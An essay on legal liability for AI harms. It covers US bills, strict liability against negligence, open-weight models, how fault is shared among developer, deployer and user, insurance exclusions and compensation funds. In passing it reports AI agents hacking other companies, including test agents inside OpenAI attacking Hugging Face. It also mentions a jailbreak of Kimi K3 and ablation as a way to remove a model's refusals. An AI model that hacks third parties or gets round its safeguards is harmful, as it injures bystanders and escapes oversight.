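Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products so that injured people could sue. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill draws partly on a model law from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group, and would also allow claims for broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous defects. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the bill would set back American AI and the economy.

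Hawley's later bill, with the Democrat Chris Murphy, is narrower and harsher. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, it would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that operators face criminal and civil liability if they know that their agent will recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against an agent hacking when they knew, or should have known, that it could. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute operators and developers.

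The bill removes the need to prove intent, at least for developers. After the disclosures of 2026, the makers of the leading models could hardly claim not to know that their agents can hack, so trials would depend on whether their precautions were reasonable. That is a negligence test with criminal penalties, which is unusual for a serious crime. Murphy wants executives to face prison. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an internet forum post and debate, includes the observation that courts usually fine a convicted company and rarely imprison its chief executive. The threat of prison might still change the behaviour of an executive with much to lose.

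The Senate talks concern rarer and larger harms. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that developers of the most capable models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

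The effect on developers would depend largely on which state laws the bill overrides. If it blocks only state safety regulations, a victim could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and might be able to use the federal duty to help show what a careful developer does. If it also blocks state tort claims and gives victims no federal right to sue, developers could face less liability than they do now. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would also override state AI regulation (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026).

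The House draft is the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, written by the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would make it easier for third parties, who never used the AI, to sue developers over harm by their agents. It is a discussion draft and may still be revised.

None of these proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

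### The case for strict liability

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged Congress at the hearing to make AI developers strictly liable. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued for strict liability at greatest length, mainly with catastrophic accidents in mind. He would treat training and deploying the most advanced models as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category American courts already apply to blasting with explosives. A blasting company must pay for the damage it causes, however careful it was.

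One argument for holding developers strictly liable is that courts are poorly placed to judge whether a developer took enough care. In an ordinary negligence case, such as a car accident, a judge can compare the driver with other drivers. To prove negligence, a victim of a rogue AI agent would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, but the most valuable precaution may have been months of further research or not building the model at all. A court would struggle to find a company careless for failing to make a discovery. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to judge the developer's care, because the developer pays for the harm regardless and decides for itself which precautions are worth their cost.

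A second reason for strict liability is that a careful developer can still do a great deal of harm. Under a negligence rule, the price of the service doesn't reflect that harm, so too many people use the service, and the victims aren't compensated. Strict liability corrects both problems by making the developer pay for the harm.

Weil also proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a danger of disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer has $10 billion to lose. Each year its agents have a one-in-100 chance of causing a break-in that costs $5 million, and a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm from the disaster is $10 million a year, but the developer can lose only its $10 billion, so its own expected loss from the disaster is $100,000 a year. Because a break-in happens on average once in 100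 years, punitive damages of $990 million per break-in would make up the missing $9.9 million a year.

The weakness of Weil's proposal is that a court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. If the true chance is a tenth of the estimate, the right award is $99 million, and if it is ten times the estimate, the right award is $9.9 billion. The proposed award would also be 198 times the actual damage, while the US Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above nine times the damage are constitutional. The proposal would therefore probably need legislation, and might fail even then. Hyperdimensional doubts that liability does much about rare disasters, because managers tend to ignore such extreme costs. It suggests collective insurance instead, modeled on the American nuclear industry.

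### The case against it

The most common objection to strict liability is that it would deprive the public of useful services. Suppose an AI tutor is worth $100 million a year to society, of which its developer keeps $20 million, and it causes $30 million of harm a year that nobody can cheaply prevent. A strictly liable developer would lose $10 million a year and close the tutor, and society would lose a net benefit of $70 million a year. Supporters reply that legislators should subsidise the tutor rather than leave a few injured people to bear the harm while everyone else benefits. They are right in principle, but legislators who impose liability seldom provide the subsidy as well.

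The objection is stronger for misuse. No developer can stop every fraudster from asking for a polite email, and making it pay for each resulting scam would mostly raise the price for honest customers. Residual manufacturer liability, where the manufacturer pays only what the wrongdoer can't, reduces this burden but doesn't remove it. A good reply is to limit strict liability to what a model or agent does against its user's wishes. Courts would then judge fraud and fake nudes under negligence, asking whether the developer had ignored a known and preventable danger. Some cases, including the suicides, would be hard to classify, but a rule that clearly covers malfunction would still settle many others.

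Opponents also fear that developers would release fewer models. Hyperdimensional points out that innovative industries have often had special protection from lawsuits, and gives covid vaccines, rocket launches, mobile phone masts and the internet as examples. These examples only partly support its conclusion, because in the first two cases the government also made some provision for victims, which a simple exemption for AI would not do. The United States has a limited compensation fund for people seriously injured by covid vaccines, and rocket companies must carry insurance to launch.

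A rule that applied only to released models could also encourage companies to keep their most capable models for internal use, where it would be hard for outsiders to see what they do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested inside OpenAI. Strict liability should therefore also cover a developer's own use of its models.

Hyperdimensional prefers contracts to tort law. AI systems would negotiate terms with each customer, and the AI company might accept more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims. Customers would know in advance what compensation they could expect, instead of depending on an unpredictable lawsuit. A reader commented that the main question is what a careless developer owes an injured third party who has no contract with it. Under the proposal, contracts could provide for bystanders, but neither party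 has much reason to protect people outside the contract, so lawmakers would have to set the minimum terms.

It also suggests a safe harbour that would protect developers from lawsuits if they follow agreed best practice. This would give them a clear target, and would suit small firms that can't predict what a jury will consider careful. A reader familiar with the car industry warned that American manufacturers already follow international safety standards and still get sued, so the protection would have to be in a statute. A fixed list would also go out of date quickly, and a developer that met it would have little reason to do more.

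In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence but making it easier for victims to win. Courts would let people recover for economic or emotional injury when a model's behavior is closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. They would also borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability, which lets a victim use the accident itself as evidence of a defect if such accidents don't normally happen without one. For example, a person whose new car bursts into flames doesn't have to identify the faulty wire. Similarly, someone hacked by an AI agent could win without identifying the error in the agent's training.

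This answers much of the argument about proof, but a developer that could show it had been careful might still escape liability. Its victims would then go uncompensated, and the price of AI services would not reflect the harm. Strict liability addresses both of these problems as well. They are tolerable for a furniture chatbot but harder to accept for agents that can break into other companies' computers, where reasonable care may leave a substantial risk and the victims gain nothing from the technology.

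### Open-weight models

Most of the duties that courts and legislators have discussed assume that the developer still controls its model. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't correct faults in downloaded copies, see what their users ask for, or close a fraudster's account. A model's refusals are also easy to remove. 葉 describes ablation, a technique for removing a model's safety limits, and reports that the British security firm Mindgard jailbroke Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which then gave dangerous information about terrorist plots, assassinations and biological weapons.

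Some safeguards last longer than others. If the developer leaves material on dangerous viruses out of the training data, nobody can recover it by disabling the model's refusals. Someone with the right data and enough computing power could still train the model further, but that takes more skill than downloading a version someone else has altered.

Liability for harm after release can therefore affect only the developer's decisions before release, when it can make the model safer or choose not to publish it. Suppose an open-weight model would be worth $200 million to its lawful users and $10 million to its developer in reputation and related sales, while misuse would cause $30 million of harm. Filtering the training data would cost $3 million and prevent $25 million of that harm.

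| | Filtering is possible | Filtering is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | Releases without filtering, net gain $180 million | Releases, net gain $180 million |
| Strict liability | Filters and releases, net gain $202 million | Does not release, no gain |
| Negligence | Filters and releases, net gain $202 million | Releases, net gain $180 million |

Strict liability is much riskier for a model that is given away than for a paid service, because the developer can't recover the damages through the price and receives only a small share of the benefits. Negligence does at least as well in both columns if the court can tell whether filtering was possible. If misuse would cause $500 million of harm and no precaution would help, the developer should not publish the model. A negligence rule achieves that only if the court is willing to treat publication itself as careless.

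A court could reasonably ask whether, before publishing the weights, the developer tested the model with its refusals removed, since it knows that somebody will remove them. It could also ask whether the developer first offered the model as an online service, where it could see how people misused it and still withdraw it. These precautions matter before publication because a developer that discovers a danger a month later can do almost nothing about it.

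More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and increase transparency. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks such models are more likely to have the opposite effect. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones.

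Liability would also achieve less if an equally capable model were available elsewhere. If 90% of the misusers in the example would switch to a competing model, keeping this one unpublished would prevent only $3 million of harm, and lawful users would still lose whatever made it better than its rivals. The substitute might also be less safe, as heroin was for some OxyContin users. An American or European judgment against a developer in China may be impossible to collect, so strict rules at home could lead users to download foreign models instead. Domestic courts could still reach companies that host a foreign model for paying customers, and those companies can monitor its use and refuse requests even though its developer can't.

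The EU's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model is not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the model into a product it sells is liable for the defects. The exemption does not apply if the supplier charges for the software or takes personal data in return, unless the data is used only to improve the software's security or compatibility. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a large company that publishes a free model to attract customers to its cloud service. Some open-weight licences restrict how people may use the model, and a model released under one may not count as open-source software. Courts will probably have to decide both points.

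## Dividing the loss when several parties are liable

Under the EU's new product liability rules, a patient harmed by a medical app may be able to sue both the firm that sells the app and the developer of the model inside it. Negligence can also make several parties liable for one harm. A court then has to decide how much the victim can collect from each defendant and how the defendants divide the loss among themselves. The choice of rule matters most when one defendant cannot pay.

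### Which rules bind the victim

Joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one liable party. According to Agent Liability EU's *AI Liability Chain*, this rule applies under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive when several companies contributed to the same damage. Under proportionate liability, each defendant owes only the share of the loss that the court assigns to it, so if one defendant is insolvent, the victim loses a share that the other defendants would have to cover under joint and several liability. American states use both rules, and many have restricted joint and several liability since the 1980s.

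A defendant that pays more than its share can claim contribution from the others. The victim keeps the money whether or not that claim succeeds.

Contracts can shift the loss again. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, and a cap limits how much the parties to a contract can recover from each other. Like terms of use, both bind only the people who agreed to them, so an injured bystander can still sue for the full loss. A cap may bind a victim who is also a customer, but the EU directive does not let companies limit their liability to injured people by contract.

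A statutory safe harbour can bind a victim who has signed no contract, because the legislature has removed the claim itself. Some safe harbours protect a company only from fines and do not affect victims' claims.

### A $10 million loss with an insolvent deployer

Suppose an engineer asks an AI calculator whether a warehouse roof can carry solar panels. The calculator invents a load rating and answers yes. The roof collapses, and a tenant loses goods worth $10 million. The model's developer knew it sometimes invented figures. The deployer, a small software firm, sold the calculator to engineers without adding a check against published load tables. The engineer, who is the user, did not verify the answer. A court assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the deployer and 20% to the engineer.

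If all three can pay, they end up paying $5 million, $3 million and $2 million under either rule. The table shows who bears the loss if the deployer is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule | Developer | Engineer | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several, tenant collects from the developer | $8.0m | $2.0m | 0 |
| Joint and several, tenant collects from the engineer | $5.0m | $5.0m | 0 |
| Joint and several, court spreads the missing share | $7.1m | $2.9m | 0 |
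| Proportionate | $5.0m | $2.0m | $3.0m |
| Joint and several only for a party with more than 50% of the fault | $5.0m | $2.0m | $3.0m |
| Proportionate, with a safe harbour for the developer | 0 | $2.0m | $8.0m |

In the first two rows, whoever pays the tenant also bears the deployer's $3 million share, because a contribution claim recovers from each other party only what that party owes. The engineer therefore bears an extra $3 million only if the tenant chooses to collect from the engineer. Dividing the missing share in proportion to the remaining fault, with five parts to the developer and two to the engineer, makes the result the same whichever defendant the tenant chooses. Some American states apply joint and several liability to a defendant with 50% or more of the fault, and others only to one with more than 50%, a difference worth $3 million to this developer.

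An indemnity does not help if the party that gave it is insolvent. Even if the deployer had promised to cover all the developer's losses, the developer would still pay $8 million in the first row.

The tenant had no way to check the calculator or choose the firm that sold it, but the developer could have required its business customers to carry insurance. That favours joint and several liability when the victim is a bystander. The usual objection is that a rich defendant with 5% of the fault may pay for everyone. There is also some evidence against the rule, since the economists Daniel Carvell, Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod found that accidental deaths fell in American states that had restricted it. One possible reason is that victims who can collect from a rich defendant don't bother to pursue a poorer one who could have prevented the accident. Spreading the share an insolvent defendant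 can't pay, or exempting defendants with very little fault, would answer the fairness objection without leaving the victim to bear the whole shortfall.

### Three ways to set the shares

The court in the example simply announced its percentages. Three recent proposals try to explain where such shares should come from.

In 2025 Mozilla published a report it had commissioned from the legal scholar Beatriz Botero Arcila. Under its framework, policymakers first choose a type of liability, then decide how the parties share it, and finally address the fact that companies know far more than victims about what went wrong. By default, every party whose fault can be shown would share responsibility, and victims would get easier access to evidence and a lighter or reversed burden of proof. Some cases would call for strict or product liability instead.

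*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025), an article by Botero Arcila in the *Journal of Tort Law*, starts from the law on suppliers of components and raw materials. American courts generally hold the maker of a component liable if the part itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial role in designing it into the finished product. Someone who sells a sound valve is not normally liable because a customer built a dangerous boiler around it. For AI, the article suggests that courts consider five factors:

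- the parties' relative expertise
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient
- the context in which the system is used
- whether a supplier should have foreseen the particular use and its risks
- how far each party took part in the outcome

Hilbert (2026), who has testified as an expert in lawsuits about AI and social media algorithms, sets out the layered-intent proposal in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. He argues that every output results from a chain of human choices. Developers choose what a model optimises for and how to train it, deployers choose its audience and safeguards, and users choose what to ask and what to do with the answer. A court would ask whether a choice is attributable to a party, whether it caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear. A party's share would be larger the more specifically its choice was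 aimed at the kind of output that did the damage. If the contributions could not be separated, joint and several liability would apply.

Hilbert compares a developer to the maker of a die, who chooses the number of sides but not the result of a throw. If throwing the same number five times in a row would cause damage, the maker is responsible for building a die that can do this, though a clear warning may shift the responsibility to the person who throws it.

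None of the three methods produces percentages, so the shares below are only one plausible way to apply each method to the collapsed roof. They assume that the developer's documents warned customers to check calculations and that the developer's staff did not help build the calculator. The last two columns show what happens if the deployer is insolvent.

| Method | Developer | Deployer | Engineer | Tenant's loss under proportionate liability | Payments by developer and engineer if the court spreads the missing share |
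|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla, developer cannot show it took care | 50% | 30% | 20% | $3.0m | $7.1m and $2.9m |
| Mozilla, developer shows it took care | 0 | 60% | 40% | $6.0m | 0 and $10.0m |
| Component suppliers | 10% | 65% | 25% | $6.5m | $2.9m and $7.1m |
| Layered intent | 30% | 45% | 25% | $4.5m | $5.5m and $4.5m |

Under Mozilla's baseline, the developer's share depends on how much fault can be proved. A developer that tested the model properly and gave a fair warning may owe nothing. The component approach puts most of the loss on the deployer, because the developer supplied a general-purpose part, while the deployer knew that engineers would rely on the calculator and could most easily have added the load tables. The layered-intent method also gives the deployer the largest share, because only the deployer aimed the system at structural calculations, but the developer still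 pays for releasing a model with a known tendency to invent figures.

The main disagreement is whether a developer should pay for a known flaw that it disclosed and could not cheaply remove. The approaches also differ on whether a developer's share should rise when it helps adapt the model but isn't careless. If the developer's staff had helped the software firm adapt the model to load calculations, the component approach would raise the developer's share sharply because the developer had taken part in the design. Layered intent would raise it too, but Mozilla's baseline would do so only if the staff had been careless.

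Judges would probably find the component factors easiest to use because they resemble existing law. The factors are harder to apply to a language model than to a valve, which can be checked against its specification, because there is no agreed standard for judging a model that gives one wrong figure in 500. Hilbert's "intent" is much looser than criminal intent. Choosing to build something with a foreseeable risk is close to ordinary negligence, so a court could reach many of the same results without the new vocabulary. All three methods also depend on a separate rule for insolvent parties. In the table, the more a method blames the small deployer, the more the tenant loses under proportionate liability.

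### What contracts do with the risk

A business that buys a complete product usually expects one supplier to answer for all of it. Loeb & Loeb's *60 Seconds on Tech & Sourcing* (2026) explains that this is hard to arrange with AI because the supplier often depends on other companies' models and data. The supplier may be unwilling to promise its customer more than the model developer has promised it.

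Like Microsoft, other large AI companies offer paying customers protection against copyright claims in their business terms. Protection against wrong answers is much rarer, and general caps on liability are often tied to the customer's fees. Customers may also have to indemnify the provider for claims that arise from the customers' own use.

A contractual cap on liability can undo a court's division of fault. Suppose the deployer in the roof case is solvent, and the tenant collects all $10 million from it. The deployer recovers $2 million from the engineer and is entitled to $5 million from the developer. If its contract with the developer caps such claims at a year's fees of $60,000, the deployer pays $7.94 million for 30% of the fault. Few small software firms could survive that loss. The cap does not bind the tenant, but if the deployer goes bankrupt, the tenant may go unpaid unless the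 tenant sues the developer directly.

Large customers can sometimes negotiate better terms. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in the filing. It also disclosed that insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. In the largest disasters, an uncapped indemnity is therefore worth only as much as the developer's own assets.

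### Insurers are withdrawing from AI risk

Insurance could solve much of the problem of insolvent deployers. Until recently, many ordinary business policies covered AI losses because they didn't mention AI, which lawyers call "silent AI". *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with "silent cyber" about twenty years ago, when insurers discovered that they were covering hacking losses they had never priced. They then excluded those losses from standard policies and sold separate cyber insurance.

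The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes these exclusions and a much broader one from the insurer Berkley.

| Exclusion | Where it applies | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
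| ISO form CG 40 47 | General liability policies | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury such as libel |
| ISO form CG 40 48 | General liability policies | Only personal and advertising injury |
| ISO form CG 35 08 | Cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |
| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Policies for directors, professional errors and fiduciaries | Almost any claim over using or developing AI, including failure to spot other people's AI content |

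CG 40 47 would remove the deployer's cover in the roof example, because a generative model produced the false rating and the tenant's loss is property damage. If the engineer's professional policy had wording like Berkley's, the engineer might also be uninsured. If neither could pay, the tenant would lose $5 million under proportionate liability, while the developer would pay the full $10 million under joint and several liability.

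Insurers worry about AI because one fault can produce many claims at once. Lyons gives the example of an AI inspection system that passes an entire defective production run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. If 1,000 businesses each have a one-in-1,000 chance a year of a $10 million loss, and the losses are independent, their insurer expects one claim a year and has less than a one-in-1,000 chance of more than five. If the businesses all use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the expected loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes from a one-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion loss. An insurer with $1 billion in reserves can sell cover for the independent losses but not for the shared failure.

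It is unclear how widely insurers use the new exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who spoke to Insurance Journal, has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the ISO forms, but insurers that get permission don't have to use them. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. McMullin expects most types of policy to adopt some exclusion soon, but thinks some insurers may prefer to charge more and keep covering AI, because businesses that use it everywhere will not want a policy that excludes it.

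Many policyholders do not know whether their insurance covers AI. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, writes that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional policies and that most clients have not checked for them. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that policies that never mention AI can also lead to disputes. Cyber insurers are working out whether an autonomous AI system counts as an attacker under definitions written for human hackers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026).

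An AI exclusion does not always leave a company uninsured. ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands* explains that courts generally read exclusions narrowly, and that an insurer may have to defend a customer against a lawsuit that mixes AI claims with others. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) adds that a separate cyber or property policy might pay when an AI failure interrupts a business. But no leading case has yet interpreted the new exclusions, and John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

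Insurers' withdrawal also removes a source of pressure for safety. LawAI, a research institute, notes that insurers profit when their customers have fewer accidents, which is why car insurers offer safety training and monitor driving. A few companies are trying this with AI. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that has raised $10 million to monitor companies' AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. That sum is tiny compared with the losses in question, so such firms may at first be more useful for monitoring than for coverage. Legislators could require businesses to carry AI insurance for dangerous uses, but this would work only if insurers were willing to sell it.

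### Funds for harms that nobody can trace

Liability shares and insurance do not help victims who cannot find anyone to sue, which is a common problem with misuse. A fund that the whole industry pays into can compensate these victims without identifying whose model caused the harm.

The best-known precedent is the American compensation fund for vaccine injuries, which Congress created in 1986 after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. An excise tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for every disease the dose protects against. Claimants must apply to the fund before they can sue a manufacturer. An official table lists injuries and how soon after vaccination each should appear, such as four hours for a severe allergic reaction. If the injury fits the table, the claimant does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it, although the government can try to show another cause.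 The fund has paid out more than $5 billion. Hilbert notes that roughly 60% of its awards come through settlements in which the government never finds that the vaccine was responsible.

The law offers faster and more certain compensation, but it limits awards for death and for pain and suffering to $250,000 each, amounts set in 1986. As part of the same trade, manufacturers received substantial protection from lawsuits.

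An AI fund would be harder to run. Doctors can say which injuries tend to follow a vaccine, but a scam that uses a cloned voice looks much like one that uses a skilled mimic. A levy of 0.1% on $100 billion of AI revenue would raise $100 million a year, enough to pay 10,000 victims $10,000 each. If a million people who had lost money to fraud applied and the fund could not tell which cases involved AI, each would get $100. A fund would work better for harms that leave evidence of AI, such as a fake nude whose maker nobody can identify.

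A flat levy also gives careful companies no advantage over careless ones. The fund could reduce this problem by charging riskier services more and by suing the responsible company if it is later identified. Hilbert sees funds as a complement to fault-based liability, which seems right because a fund that replaced lawsuits would leave developers with little financial reason to prevent harm.

For disasters, Hilbert points to the American nuclear industry. Each operator buys private insurance, and if an accident exceeds that coverage, all operators must pay into a common pool, up to a limit. Operators therefore have some reason to care about one another's safety. The few developers of the most capable AI models could form a similar pool. But if one developer's failure also ruined public confidence in the others, they would have to pay just as their own revenue was falling.

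### Logs, proof and small firms

Dividing fault requires evidence, and no single party has all of it. The developer has its test results and the model's version history. The deployer has its instructions to the model and, usually, the conversations. The user knows what they did with the answer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* warns that victims may be unable to prove what caused the harm without the companies' records.

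Formal inventories can help. Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026) describes a list of a system's models, versions, training data and software, like a machine's parts list. It would show which version of the model calculated the load on the roof, but not what the engineer typed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes a record that runs from the source data to the final action, with an entry each time one AI agent hands work to another. These entries matter when several companies' agents complete a task together.

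The EU AI Act requires both providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. But victims usually have three years to sue under the Product Liability Directive, so the logs may be deleted before they do. Logs can also be lost if the deployer becomes insolvent. If the software firm in the roof case closes and nobody pays for its servers, the developer and the engineer lose the evidence of how much of the fault was the deployer's. A contract could require the deployer to store a copy with its cloud host. Keeping all logs for years would cost more and put users' privacy at risk, so longer retention makes most sense for uses that can cause serious injury or large losses.

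The burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation suggested that lawmakers consider shifting the burden, and the cost of experts, from victims to defendants. Hilbert proposes that courts presume a defect when a system causes a foreseeable type of harm, unless the company proves that it took care and had no reasonable safer design.

Under Superfund, the American law on polluted land, a polluter can similarly be liable for the whole clean-up unless it proves that its part of the damage is separable. In 2009 the Supreme Court accepted a division that left two railway companies with 9% of the cost, based on how much of the site they had owned, for how long, and which chemicals had been spilled there. Responsibility for an AI error can't be divided by measures like land area and years of ownership, so under such a rule AI companies would often fail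 to prove their shares and remain liable for everything. But the victim would not have to pay to reconstruct how several firms' software interacted.

These presumptions are hard on small firms if they apply equally to every defendant. A shop with ten employees cannot prove how a rented model was trained. A fairer version would make each party prove only facts about what it controlled. The shop would produce its tests and complaint records, and the developer would produce its own.

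Small firms also gain little from contribution claims. If a chatbot's false promise costs a shop $650, the shop will not spend thousands on an expert to show that the model's developer was half to blame, so it bears the whole loss. Standard contracts in which developers accept a fixed percentage of small claims would avoid the expense of an expert, though few developers have a commercial reason to offer them.

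Insurance exclusions can also leave small businesses without cover for legal costs. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* describes a hypothetical five-person marketing shop that uses AI to write an advertisement, is sued over a trademark and finds that its latest policy renewal excluded generative AI. A large company could pay its own lawyers, but the shop might have to close before a court decided whether it was at fault.

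Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer that builds a small firm's software into its product can agree in advance not to reclaim damages from that firm. The injured person can still sue the small firm directly, so the agreement protects the firm only if the injured person sues the manufacturer instead.
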